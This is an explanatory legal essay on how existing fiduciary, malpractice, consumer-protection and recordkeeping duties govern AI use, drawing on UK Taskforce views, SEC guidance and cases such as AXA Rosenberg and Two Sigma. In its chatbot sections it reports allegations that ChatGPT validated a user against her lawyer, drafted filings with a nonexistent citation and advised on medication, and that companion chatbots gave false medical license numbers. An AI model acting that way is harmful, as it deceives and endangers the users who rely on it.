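# How far existing fiduciary and professional duties govern the use of AI

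## The duties that existed before AI, and who enforces them

Fiduciary and professional duties are the legal obligations that advisers, lawyers, doctors, banks and insurers owe to people who depend on their skill or trust them with money. Courts and legislatures established most of these duties long before AI, and few of them refer to it. They still apply when an adviser uses a model to pick funds or a hospital uses one to read scans. Anyone who deploys such a system for clients or patients therefore needs to know what the duties require and the consequences of breaching them. The duties also bear on AI safety, since the prospect of those consequences may or may not give companies enough reason to build systems that serve the people they affect.

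### Four families of duty

A fiduciary must act in the interests of the person they serve. Suppose a retired teacher hands her savings to an investment adviser. If he puts them in a fund he has never looked into, he breaches the duty of care, which requires competent, well-founded advice or management. If he picks the fund because it pays him a commission, and doesn't tell her, he breaches the duty of loyalty, which forbids him to put his own interest first without her informed consent.

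The main American statute, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, does not expressly state a fiduciary duty, but the Supreme Court found one in it in 1963, in *SEC v. Capital Gains*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, had sued a firm that bought shares, recommended them to its subscribers and sold once the price had risen. The law firm WSGR recounts in a 2023 article that the SEC sought only disclosure of the practice, so the Court never decided whether the firm had to stop it. The SEC published its broader reading of both duties in 2019.

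Professional negligence, which Americans call malpractice, is harm caused by a professional who showed less skill than is expected of a competent member of the profession. A common example is a lawyer who misses the deadline for filing a client's claim. This can be negligence even if the lawyer was loyal to the client and meant only to help.

Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A gym breaks this law if it advertises free cancellation and then charges members who cancel. The law applies to sellers whether or not they belong to a profession, including companies that sell software directly to the public. It can also cover services close to professional care. A post about *Chiles v. Salazar* on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, cites the New Jersey case *Ferguson v. JONAH* as an example of liability for conversion therapy under a state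 consumer fraud law. Conversion therapy tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity.

A recordkeeping duty is an obligation to create, keep and produce records of specified business or professional activity. An investment adviser who emails a recommendation to a client must keep the email for years, so that an SEC examiner can read it. The other three duties depend on this one. For example, a client who wants to show that advice was careless needs some evidence of what the adviser knew and did.

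### Who enforces them, and whether anyone must prove harm

The four families differ most in who can bring a case and what that person has to show. The table gives the usual American position.

| Duty | Who enforces it | Usual sanction | Proof of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty of an investment adviser | SEC | Penalties, surrender of profits, exclusion from the industry | Not needed |
| | Client, mostly under state law | Damages, or the adviser's improper profit | Needed for damages |
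| Professional negligence | Client or patient, in court | Damages | Always needed |
| | Licensing body, for the same conduct | Fine, probation, loss of license | Usually not needed |
| Consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | Orders to stop, refunds, penalties | Not needed for deception; likely injury is enough for unfairness |
| | Consumers, where a state statute lets them sue | Damages, sometimes multiplied | Usually a loss of some kind |
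| Recordkeeping duty | Regulator; a court, when evidence is missing | Fines, censure; penalties in the lawsuit | Not needed by a regulator |

A regulator's case can differ from a victim's because it may not require proof of loss, as a Supreme Court decision of June 4, 2026 shows. The SEC had sued a Mr. Sripetch over fraudulent penny-stock schemes. He consented to judgment but objected when the SEC sought more than $4.1 million in disgorgement, an order to hand over the profits of wrongdoing. According to Katten's *The Supreme Court Rejects Further Limits on SEC Disgorgement*, he argued that the SEC had no evidence of investor losses, and hence no victims who could receive the money. The Court unanimously rejected the argument. *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, by Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026), quotes the opinion as saying that traditional equitable principles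 "do not require a showing of pecuniary loss". Disgorgement does require a profit, however, so if an adviser used an AI system carelessly and gained nothing by it, the SEC would have to seek a penalty instead.

Licensing bodies have a similar freedom. According to Notice & Comment, they need not address what caused a complainant's injury, because they don't award the complainant damages. The US Supreme Court relied partly on this difference between licensing discipline and malpractice liability in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had forbidden licensed counselors to practice conversion therapy on minors, and a counselor who used only talk challenged the ban as a restriction on speech. Colorado compared its law to malpractice liability. The Court answered that malpractice demands "exacting proof of injury caused by breach of duty", whereas the Colorado law threatened fines, probation and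 loss of license for expressing a view.

Where enforcement does not require proof of harm, it depends on an official choosing to act. Notice & Comment observes that state boards may be lax because they lack resources or want to protect fellow practitioners. An injured client can sue without anyone's permission, but has to prove much more.

### The elements of a negligence claim

A claimant in negligence must establish duty, breach, causation and loss. The lawyer who missed the deadline owed her client a duty because she had accepted the case, and she breached it because a competent lawyer would have filed on time. To establish causation, the client must show that the loss would not have occurred *but for* the breach. The negligence claim may fail at this point if the original case was hopeless, because the missed deadline then caused no loss. The loss is whatever the original case was worth.

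English law also limits a professional's liability for a mistake to losses within the scope of the duty they assumed. *The evolving standard*, by Vandercruyssen and Drawbell, cites *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* for this rule.

A claim that looks strong on its facts can still fail because the claimant cannot prove causation. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (UK Supreme Court, 2023), the family of a man who died after a cardiac arrest argued that his cardiologist should have discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with him. The Scottish courts found no negligence and added that the claim would have failed anyway, because the family had not shown on the balance of probabilities that the omission caused his death. The Supreme Court dismissed the family's appeal.

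AI makes causation harder to prove. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the reasons for a system's output may be impossible to discover, but that a claimant must still satisfy the "but for" test.

### How practice fixes the standard of care

The standard of care is the level of skill and caution against which a court judges a professional's conduct. In England the starting point is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, suffered fractures during electroconvulsive treatment after nobody had warned him of the risk. Brooke (2015), in *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)*, recounts that Bolam's expert always told patients what the treatment involved, while a defense expert thought the dangers minimal and would say nothing unless the patient asked. The judge told the jury that a doctor is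 not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

Forty years later, *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* tested how much deference this requires. A two-year-old in hospital with breathing difficulties had two severe episodes, and the doctor on call did not come. After a third, he suffered cardiac arrest and brain damage. The health authority admitted that the doctor should have attended, but she testified that she would not have put a tube into his airway (intubated him), the one step that would have saved him. The case therefore depended on whether a competent doctor could have made that choice. Five experts said that any competent doctor would have intubated, and three said that intubation would have been inappropriate. The trial judge doubted the defense experts'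 logic but did not think it was his place to prefer one respectable body of opinion to another, so the claim failed.

In 1997 the House of Lords accepted that a judge may reject professional opinion, but only where that opinion "cannot be logically supported at all". *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, objects that choosing between rival experts is a judge's ordinary work, and that the test lets the profession whose standards are in dispute decide the question. It also points to one of the rare cases in which judges did reject accepted practice. The defendants were lawyers, whose work judges know and feel able to condemn. If that is right, the defence that colleagues also do not check AI output is weaker for a lawyer than for a doctor.

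American law outside medicine has long been less deferential to custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that went to sea without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire trade can be too slow to take up "new and available devices", so custom was only evidence of reasonable care. Doctors were an exception for most of the twentieth century, when custom set their standard of care. In *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, Peters (2024) rejects the two usual reasons for this exception, which are that lay jurors should not second-guess medicine and that doctors as a class put patients before profit. He notes that fifteen years after a major study had established the value of strict glucose control, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests, and that many doctors now have financial interests that conflict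 with their patients'.

The exception is shrinking. By Peters's count, about forty percent of states had by 2000 begun to judge physicians by what a reasonable physician would have done rather than by what physicians usually do. In 2024 the American Law Institute approved a similar test. The institute is a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, and courts often follow its summaries of the law. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) quotes the test, which defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers". Peters advised the drafters and so is not neutral about the test's merits. The American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) includes a caution that many courts will continue to rely significantly on prevailing practice.

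The new test still does not let jurors apply their own idea of caution. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held an ophthalmologist negligent for not testing a 32-year-old for glaucoma, even though the profession did not routinely screen patients under 40 and the risk at that age was one in 25,000. The Institute treats that case as an anomaly in its commentary.

Written guidelines carry different weight in the two countries. Under the Institute's text, a doctor who followed an authoritative guideline can cite that in defense, but a patient cannot prove a breach merely by showing that the doctor departed from one. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell write that in England, falling below applicable guidance may point towards breach, and compliance will not automatically defeat a claim. Relying on a professional body's advice about AI therefore gives a deployer some protection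 in both countries, but not immunity.

Professional practice sets the standard, so the standard changes as practice changes. A tool too unreliable to use this year may later become one that a competent professional would be expected at least to consider. Until then, there may be no settled practice, and experts on each side will testify about what competent peers ought to do with a tool that few of them know well.

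### Neutral rules, broad standards and advance rules

Most of these duties are technology-neutral, meaning they apply to an activity whatever tool someone uses to carry it out. The fullest statement of that position for AI is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that English law "has frequently accommodated novel and disruptive technical developments". The statement does not bind courts, though English judges have adopted earlier Taskforce statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* describes the Taskforce as an industry-led initiative whose job is to promote English law. One would expect such a body to find English law adequate, so that finding needs testing against actual disputes.

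A neutral rule can also produce different results for different tools. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence, so the claimant need not show that the employer was at fault. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for its failures, as Stevens & Bolton report. If a firm replaces a clerk with software, the client must therefore show fault in how the firm or its staff chose, tested or supervised the system, unless a contract covers the loss or the firm owes a non-delegable duty, for which it stays liable whoever or whatever does the work.

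"Take reasonable care" is a broad standard, and a court decides what it required after something has gone wrong. An advance rule requires something specific, such as a test, a license or an audit, before any harm occurs. The SEC proposed one in 2023 for advisers and brokers who use predictive technology. Under the ordinary duty of loyalty, disclosure and informed consent can cure many conflicts of interest. The proposal would have removed that option and made firms eliminate or neutralize the conflict. The law firm WSGR objected that the definition of the technology seemed to cover something as simple as a spreadsheet. WSGR advises businesses the rule would have affected, but its objection has merit. The SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025.

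Rules offer certainty and equal treatment, but they often cover more than the harm that prompted them. Standards fit the facts of each case, but verdicts vary with the jury and the lawyers. In the United States, the Constitution now affects the choice between them when the professional's work consists of speech. After *Chiles*, a rule that dictates what a counselor may say to clients faces the strictest judicial review, but according to Notice & Comment, the decision leaves malpractice suits and case-by-case discipline intact. Justice Jackson dissented. According to The ALI Adviser's *Chiles v. Salazar*, her view was that Colorado was enforcing the standard of care through licensing, as states have long done.

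### From the deployer to the developer

Existing duties fall mainly on the deployer, the professional or firm that uses an AI system in its work or offers it to the public. The developer, who builds the underlying model, has far more control over how the system behaves. A vendor, who sells a product built on the model, often stands between them. An alignment incentive is a reason, here the prospect of legal liability, for developers and deployers to make an AI system act in the interests of those it serves and affects. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes building legal rules and methods into AI systems from using law to govern the companies that make and use them. Alignment incentives belong to the second project, since the law puts pressure on a company, which may or may not respond by changing the system.

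A deployer's liability leads to changes in the model only if several things happen. The injured person must notice the harm and either win a claim or prompt an official to act. The deployer must then find it cheaper to demand a better system than to add a human check, buy insurance or stop using AI. The vendor must pass the demand on to the developer, and the developer must care about losing the business. A developer with bargaining power can interrupt this process by writing contracts that leave the loss with its customers.

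Claimants can also sue the developer directly, within limits. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. Strict liability for defective products, which requires no proof of fault, would apply only where AI is part of a physical product. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that a developer's exposure to liability grows as its system can do more without human input. This matters for AI agents, which carry out several steps with little or no human review. In England, a deployer who has paid a claimant can also seek a contribution from a developer who is liable for the same damage.

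Even a perfect chain from client to developer would leave some people unprotected, because a fiduciary owes loyalty only to particular people. A bank, for example, usually owes no fiduciary duty to a loan applicant it rejects. Any legal incentive to treat that applicant well has to come from consumer protection law or a lending statute.

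## Deciding whether a duty applies and who owes it

A deployer needs to know whether anyone owes a professional duty before asking what that duty requires of an AI system. Four questions settle most cases. Does a licensed or registered person or firm stand behind the advice? Is the recipient that professional's client or patient? If not, has someone undertaken to help the recipient with her own problem, so that she reasonably relies on them? Or is there only a product and a user? If so, a claim must rest on ordinary negligence, product liability or consumer protection law.

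Whether someone undertook the work matters because a person can owe a duty without a license. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), a notary drafted a will that left a man's entire estate to his sister but failed to have it properly witnessed, so she received only one-eighth. The California Supreme Court held the notary liable to her in negligence, although he was not a lawyer and had no right to draft wills for others.

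| Deployment | License or registration | Client or patient | Undertaking to help | Who owes a professional duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor reads a scan with a diagnostic tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | The doctor, and often the hospital |
| A firm runs an automated investment service | Yes, the firm's | Yes | Yes | The firm |
| Someone asks a general chatbot for legal advice | No | Disputed | Disputed | Possibly nobody |

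### A doctor with a diagnostic tool

A radiologist owes a duty of care to the patient whose scan she reads. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that she owes this duty whether or not she uses AI. The software may change what careful work involves, but she is still responsible for doing it.

The Taskforce gave this example in its Legal Statement of July 7, 2026, which a team of barristers wrote and revised after a public consultation. The Statement covers unintended harm. It has no legal force, but Mishcon de Reya expects courts to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). Few AI cases have reached English courts, so for now the Statement is an expert prediction of what judges will decide.

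The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce generally concludes that England needs no special liability regime for AI. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain, and negligence to govern most of the rest. It defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and attributes the legal difficulty to unpredictable outputs, hidden reasoning and the user's limited control. The conclusion has at least one exception. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind the Taskforce's Statement, writes that restricting strict product liability to physical products leaves a gap that may need legislation.

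The Taskforce's reasoning about responsibility starts from the point that AI is not a legal person (a human being, company or other body that can owe duties and be sued). A patient therefore cannot sue the software. A hospital cannot be vicariously liable for the software either, because software cannot commit a legal wrong. The hospital is still vicariously liable if a radiologist it employs uses the software negligently.

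The radiologist may, however, have been careful and the tool wrong. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) points out that she will argue it was reasonable to rely on the tool, in which case the negligence claim against her fails. The hospital then has no vicarious liability either, because no employee was negligent.

A non-delegable duty can fill this gap. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. The Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is integral to the care it took responsibility for. An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is also non-delegable, as is the duty of anyone whose operations on a highway endanger its users. The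 Taskforce added this analysis after the consultation, and Mishcon de Reya reads it to mean that the holder of such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

Even where a hospital can be liable without being at fault, someone else may have to be at fault. In *Woodland v Essex* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered brain damage during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty, but that it would be liable only if the contractor had been negligent. If judges apply that condition to AI, a patient might have to show that the developer was negligent. No court has yet decided whether a hospital would be liable for an AI error that a careful developer could not have prevented.

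### An automated investment adviser

A robo-adviser is a firm that gives investment advice online through an algorithm. A customer typically answers questions about her age, savings and tolerance for loss, and the software chooses a portfolio. A human adviser might never look at her answers.

These firms came under the Investment Advisers Act because Congress defined an adviser by activity. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) summarizes the definition as any person or firm in the business of providing advice, recommendations, reports or analyses about securities for compensation. A firm that meets the definition must register with the SEC unless an exemption applies. The definition does not require a human to work out the advice.

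In February 2017 the SEC's staff published guidance for robo-advisers on disclosure, the suitability of advice and compliance programs. The accompanying release (SEC, 2017) describes robo-advisers as registered investment advisers and confirms that the fiduciary obligations of the Investment Advisers Act apply to them. Willkie's *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers* (2017) lists full and fair disclosure of all material facts to clients among these obligations. The staff let firms choose how to meet their obligations. Because the guidance was for firms that had already registered, the staff did not have to decide when software from an unregistered company amounts to advice.

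In a speech to the fund industry's trade association on February 3, 2026, Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, said he wanted funds to stop relying on emailed PDFs of long legal documents. Investors could instead put questions to an AI agent trained on those documents and get answers in plain English. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) reports that he acknowledged open questions about whether such a tool would count as marketing or as investment advice, whether it would require registration, who would be responsible for its errors, and how firms would supervise it.

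Disclosure and advice could be hard to keep separate in a conversation. An investor might ask the agent what a fund charges, which it could answer from the prospectus. If she then says that she is 62 and asks whether the fund suits her, a helpful answer starts to look like a recommendation. The US Advisers Act exempts genuine publishers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters that gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. A reply written for one investor's circumstances fits the exemption poorly.

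Daly said the liability problems "should not be insurmountable", as quoted in Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). He invited firms to propose pilot programs or request no-action letters, in which SEC staff state that they would not recommend enforcement over a described plan. A speech doesn't change the law, and a no-action letter addresses only the facts the firm presented. A company that builds a general model and never approaches the SEC would get no answer this way.

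Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have pressed the SEC's chairman for the agency's view of advice given through AI agents. They named the accountability of AI developers as one of their concerns. Debevoise notes that the developer of an agent that helps other people place trades could count as a broker, depending on what the agent does.

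### A general chatbot asked for legal advice

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. The insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, approved her claim in 2019 and ended her benefits in 2021. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. She gave up all her claims, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again. A year later she wrote to her lawyer, hoping to reopen it, and he explained why she couldn't.

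The rest of this account comes from the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois on March 4, 2026. Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and the answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the case. The judge denied it, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". According to Nippon Life, she used ChatGPT to help prepare 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices in that case. She filed another 44 motions and similar papers in a second lawsuit. One filing cited a decision that does not exist.

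Nippon Life makes three claims under Illinois law:

- **Interference with a contract.** OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it.
- **Abuse of process.** She used the courts for an improper purpose, namely revenge, and OpenAI aided her.
- **Unlicensed practice of law.** OpenAI, through ChatGPT, gave legal advice and drafted legal papers without a license.

The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, an article on Legal.io.

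OpenAI moved to dismiss the case in May, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). It also argued that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses the company of contradicting itself, since it also praised ChatGPT as a tool that advances access to justice. The two positions are compatible, however, because a tool can help people without lawyers even if it has no knowledge or intent, as a book of legal forms does.

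A better answer to OpenAI is that the defendant is a company, run by people who can know and intend things. Nippon Life made this point in its reply, arguing that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model and that its monitoring of chats made it aware of Dela Torre's. The second argument looks weak because the complaint describes general systems for detecting abuse and tracking quality, which would not necessarily bring one user's settlement to anyone's attention. Nippon Life has also cited OpenAI's description of its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal in a hacking incident. OpenAI's response to this kind of argument is that persistence is not the same as desiring an outcome.

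Intent matters less to the licensing claim, which depends on whether OpenAI was practicing law. Illinois courts define practice broadly to include "all advice to clients, and all action taken for them" in legal matters. ChatGPT's motion for Dela Torre closely resembles that work, but Nippon Life still has to show that a chatbot's user is a client. Kalish adds that Nippon Life relied on a nineteenth-century statute about unlicensed persons and did not plead a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services, which he considers the obvious fit. If the claim fails, the outcome may therefore show little about how the 1917 statute applies.

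When Kalish wrote on October 9, 2026, the court had not yet ruled on OpenAI's motion. The issue affects more than one insurer, since two studies Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people who represent themselves. Even if Nippon Life won on every claim, that would not establish that OpenAI owed its user, Dela Torre, a professional duty. Nippon Life was her opponent, and none of its claims depends on OpenAI having owed her competent advice.

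### Chatbots that claim to hold a license

Pennsylvania has brought a simpler case, over a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed doctor. The chatbot was on Character.AI, a site run by Character Technologies where users create characters and converse with them. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State alleges that a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He said he felt sad, empty and tired, and the character mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it held a Pennsylvania license, it said it did and gave a false license number. Users had by then interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

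The state filed its case on May 1, 2026, to stop what it calls the unlawful practice of medicine. Its Medical Practice Act does not require it to show that the chatbot injured anyone. The false license also avoids some of the difficulty in *Nippon Life*, because a court need not decide where general information ends and professional advice begins if the system has claimed to be a professional.

Other companies' systems do the same. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, tested chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI for the news organization Spotlight PA, and all five gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when prompted. In some tests, the reporter had written the description that made the chatbot a doctor. Those tests show that the systems will play a licensed doctor on request, which is less alarming than making a false claim to someone who believes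 the doctor is real.

A court may never decide the case against Character Technologies, which has since entered bankruptcy. On October 14, 2026, forty attorneys general asked for safeguards in any sale of the business because they feared that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' access (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

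Users and their families have sued OpenAI over medical advice. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, and so effectively practiced medicine without a license. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* covers a suit by a man who blames ChatGPT's advice for a mental health crisis. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a Florida pastor who alleges that inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he suffered a pulmonary embolism. These claims are still only allegations, but the cases are better tests than *Nippon Life* of what a developer owes its users, because they were brought by the people who received the advice or by their families.

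Several legislatures have acted without waiting for the courts. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. New York legislators have advanced a bill that would forbid chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. Prohibitions like these apply without anyone having to prove a professional relationship.

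### The same advice from a lawyer and from a chatbot

It seems to follow that the same advice carries a professional duty when it comes from a licensed person and often carries none when it comes from a general chatbot. Dela Torre, for example, took the same problem to a lawyer and to a chatbot in the same week. If her lawyer had told her that she could reopen the case and had then drafted those motions, she could have sued him for malpractice for any money she lost as a result, and the licensing authorities could have disciplined him. To win a negligence claim against OpenAI, she would first have to persuade a court that the company owed her a duty of care. She would also have to answer for the filings herself, because she submitted them.

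The case of the notary and the will is the strongest reason to doubt the inference. The notary had no license to practice law, but the court held him liable because he had taken on a particular piece of legal work and done it badly. A judge could likewise find that OpenAI took on legal work when ChatGPT produced a motion based on Dela Torre's facts for use in her case. OpenAI would reply that it offers the same automated service to everybody and agreed to represent nobody. Its terms may help its defense. According to Nippon Life, OpenAI changed its policies on October 29, 2025, to prohibit users from seeking tailored legal advice. The change came months after Dela Torre's first motions, so it does little for OpenAI in her case, but future users will find it harder to argue that the company undertook to advise them.

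A chatbot's developer may also owe an ordinary duty of care even if it owes no professional one. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's suggestion that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models beneath most chatbots, may owe a duty where a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm. People plainly ask chatbots about their legal problems, so that use is foreseeable. But a court would then measure OpenAI against a reasonable developer, which might release a system that gives worse legal advice than any competent lawyer would. Some scholars would go further and treat developers as fiduciaries, but they are proposing new law.

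The inference therefore holds for professional duties, at least until a court finds an undertaking in what a chatbot does for its user. But the inference depends on who deploys the model. If a law firm puts the same model on its website to answer its clients' questions, the firm has a license and a client relationship, and it owes those clients competent advice regardless of what produced the answer. Under existing law, a company whose users have no lawyer to catch a mistake therefore owes a lighter duty than a law firm whose lawyers might catch it, or no duty at all.

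## How investment firms and banks must test and monitor a system

An investment adviser that relies on AI owes its clients the same care as one that doesn't, but no SEC rule explains how to test the software. (The SEC's withdrawn proposal on predictive tools dealt with conflicts of interest.) Advisers have to work out the steps from two general texts and from cases in which the SEC penalized firms whose models went wrong. Brokers and banks have more detailed guidance from their own supervisors, though most of it is not binding.

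### From the duty of care to practical steps

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides an adviser's duty of care into three parts, which *SEC Interpretation Offers Clarification on an Investment Adviser's Duties* (Williams and Lamb, 2019) summarizes. An adviser must give advice in the client's best interest, seek the best execution of trades when it chooses the broker, and keep monitoring for as long as the relationship calls for it. To give advice in the client's best interest, the adviser must reasonably investigate the investment so that it does not rely on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information".

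The SEC was writing about investments rather than software, but if a model scores the funds an adviser recommends, the score is part of the information behind the advice. An adviser who doesn't know roughly how the model works, or how often it is wrong, has not investigated properly.

The SEC adopted Rule 206(4)-7, which advisers call the compliance rule, in 2003. It requires every registered adviser to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Advisers Act, review them at least once a year, and appoint a chief compliance officer. A written policy is not enough if the adviser doesn't carry it out. *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an adviser paid a $175,000 penalty under a separate rule on identity theft because it had failed to implement its prevention program.

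Neither text lists steps for testing a model, so the table gives steps derived from both, for an example firm whose staff use a language model to draft portfolio recommendations.

| Step | Legal basis | What the firm would do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool | Duty to investigate the basis of advice | Find out what data the model uses and which clients it serves badly |
| Test it for its actual use | Duty to fit advice to the client | Run old client files through it, including difficult ones, and compare its drafts with good human advice |
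| Limit who can change it | Compliance rule | Require a second person to approve any change to its instructions or settings |
| Monitor it | Duty to monitor; annual review | Check a sample of drafts each month, and test again after every update |
| Repair faults promptly | Duty of care; compliance rule | Give a named person the power to switch it off and a deadline for the repair |
| Tell affected clients | Duty of loyalty; ban on fraud | Explain what went wrong, when, and which accounts it touched |
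| Make good their loss | Contract and state law; SEC settlements | Calculate what each account would have earned without the fault, and pay the difference |

The last step, a refund, has the weakest basis in the two texts because neither requires one, though in practice the SEC has expected one when it settles. The earlier steps require only reasonable care, so an adviser who tested a model sensibly and still missed an obscure fault may not have breached the duty.

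Many advisers use a vendor's model and cannot inspect or repair its code. They can still test what it does, restrict its use and stop using it. They also need the vendor to warn them before changing the model, because earlier test results may not apply to the updated version.

### AXA Rosenberg: an error that the firm hid

AXA Rosenberg managed money with a computer model developed by its co-founder, Barr Rosenberg. One part estimated the risks of each share. Another, the optimizer, weighed those risks against expected returns and chose a portfolio.

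In 2007 programmers connected a new risk component to the optimizer. According to the SEC's order, some information reached the optimizer as decimals and some as percentages, and the code did not convert them to the same scale. The optimizer therefore gave too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as exposure to a single industry. Clients saw only disappointing returns, which the firm blamed on market volatility.

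Rosenberg learned of the error in June 2009. The SEC (2011) found that he told others to keep quiet about it and not to fix it immediately, and that he denied the model had any significant errors. According to the SEC's account of the case, *AXA Rosenberg*, a senior executive argued that the group's chief executive should be told. The chief executive found out in November 2009, after the SEC had announced an examination. Clients did not find out until April 2010.

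According to a case summary from NYU Law, the SEC charged three AXA Rosenberg companies with securities fraud in February 2011. They settled without admitting the findings, paid clients $217 million for their losses and paid a $25 million penalty. They had to hire an independent consultant to study their compliance procedures. Rosenberg himself paid another $2.5 million and accepted a ban from the industry. The SEC describes these as its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model.

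The first failure was in testing, in 2007. A tester could have given the model two portfolios that differed only in their shared risks and checked that it treated them differently. Reviewing finished portfolios one at a time would probably not have exposed the error, because a portfolio with slightly too much industry risk looks much like any other. Two years later, the firm did not fix the error promptly or tell its clients about it, and these failures turned a programming mistake into fraud.

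### Two Sigma: a weakness that staff kept reporting

Two Sigma is a quantitative investment firm that manages more than $150 billion, according to Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprints*. Its models depended partly on parameters, numerical settings that affect how much of each security a model buys or sells. The firm kept some of these parameters in a database that researchers and other employees could change. They could therefore change what an approved model did without changing its code.

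One group of parameters removed redundancy between models. Without them, two models responding to the same signal could lead the firm to buy twice as much of a share as it intended. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* reports that employees alerted senior management to the problem in early 2019. Several people, including a co-founder, proposed solutions but could not agree on one. In January 2022 a senior engineer wrote that it was "dangerous to allow this".

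One employee then made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made. The firm began to deal with the weakness only in 2023. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that Two Sigma had settled charges of breaching its fiduciary duties by failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities. The firm had repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts during the investigation, and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments* (2025) lists additional charges over Two Sigma's policies, its supervision of the employee and its treatment of potential whistleblowers. Two Sigma's separation agreements had required departing employees to state that they had filed no complaint with a government agency.

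Two Sigma failed to limit who could change its models, and failed to fix this weakness after its own staff noticed it. Its monitoring therefore worked at least well enough to find the problem. The staff's written warnings made the SEC's case easier because they showed how long the firm had known. Keeping no record of such warnings is no safer, though, because a firm without them will find it hard to show that it monitored anything.

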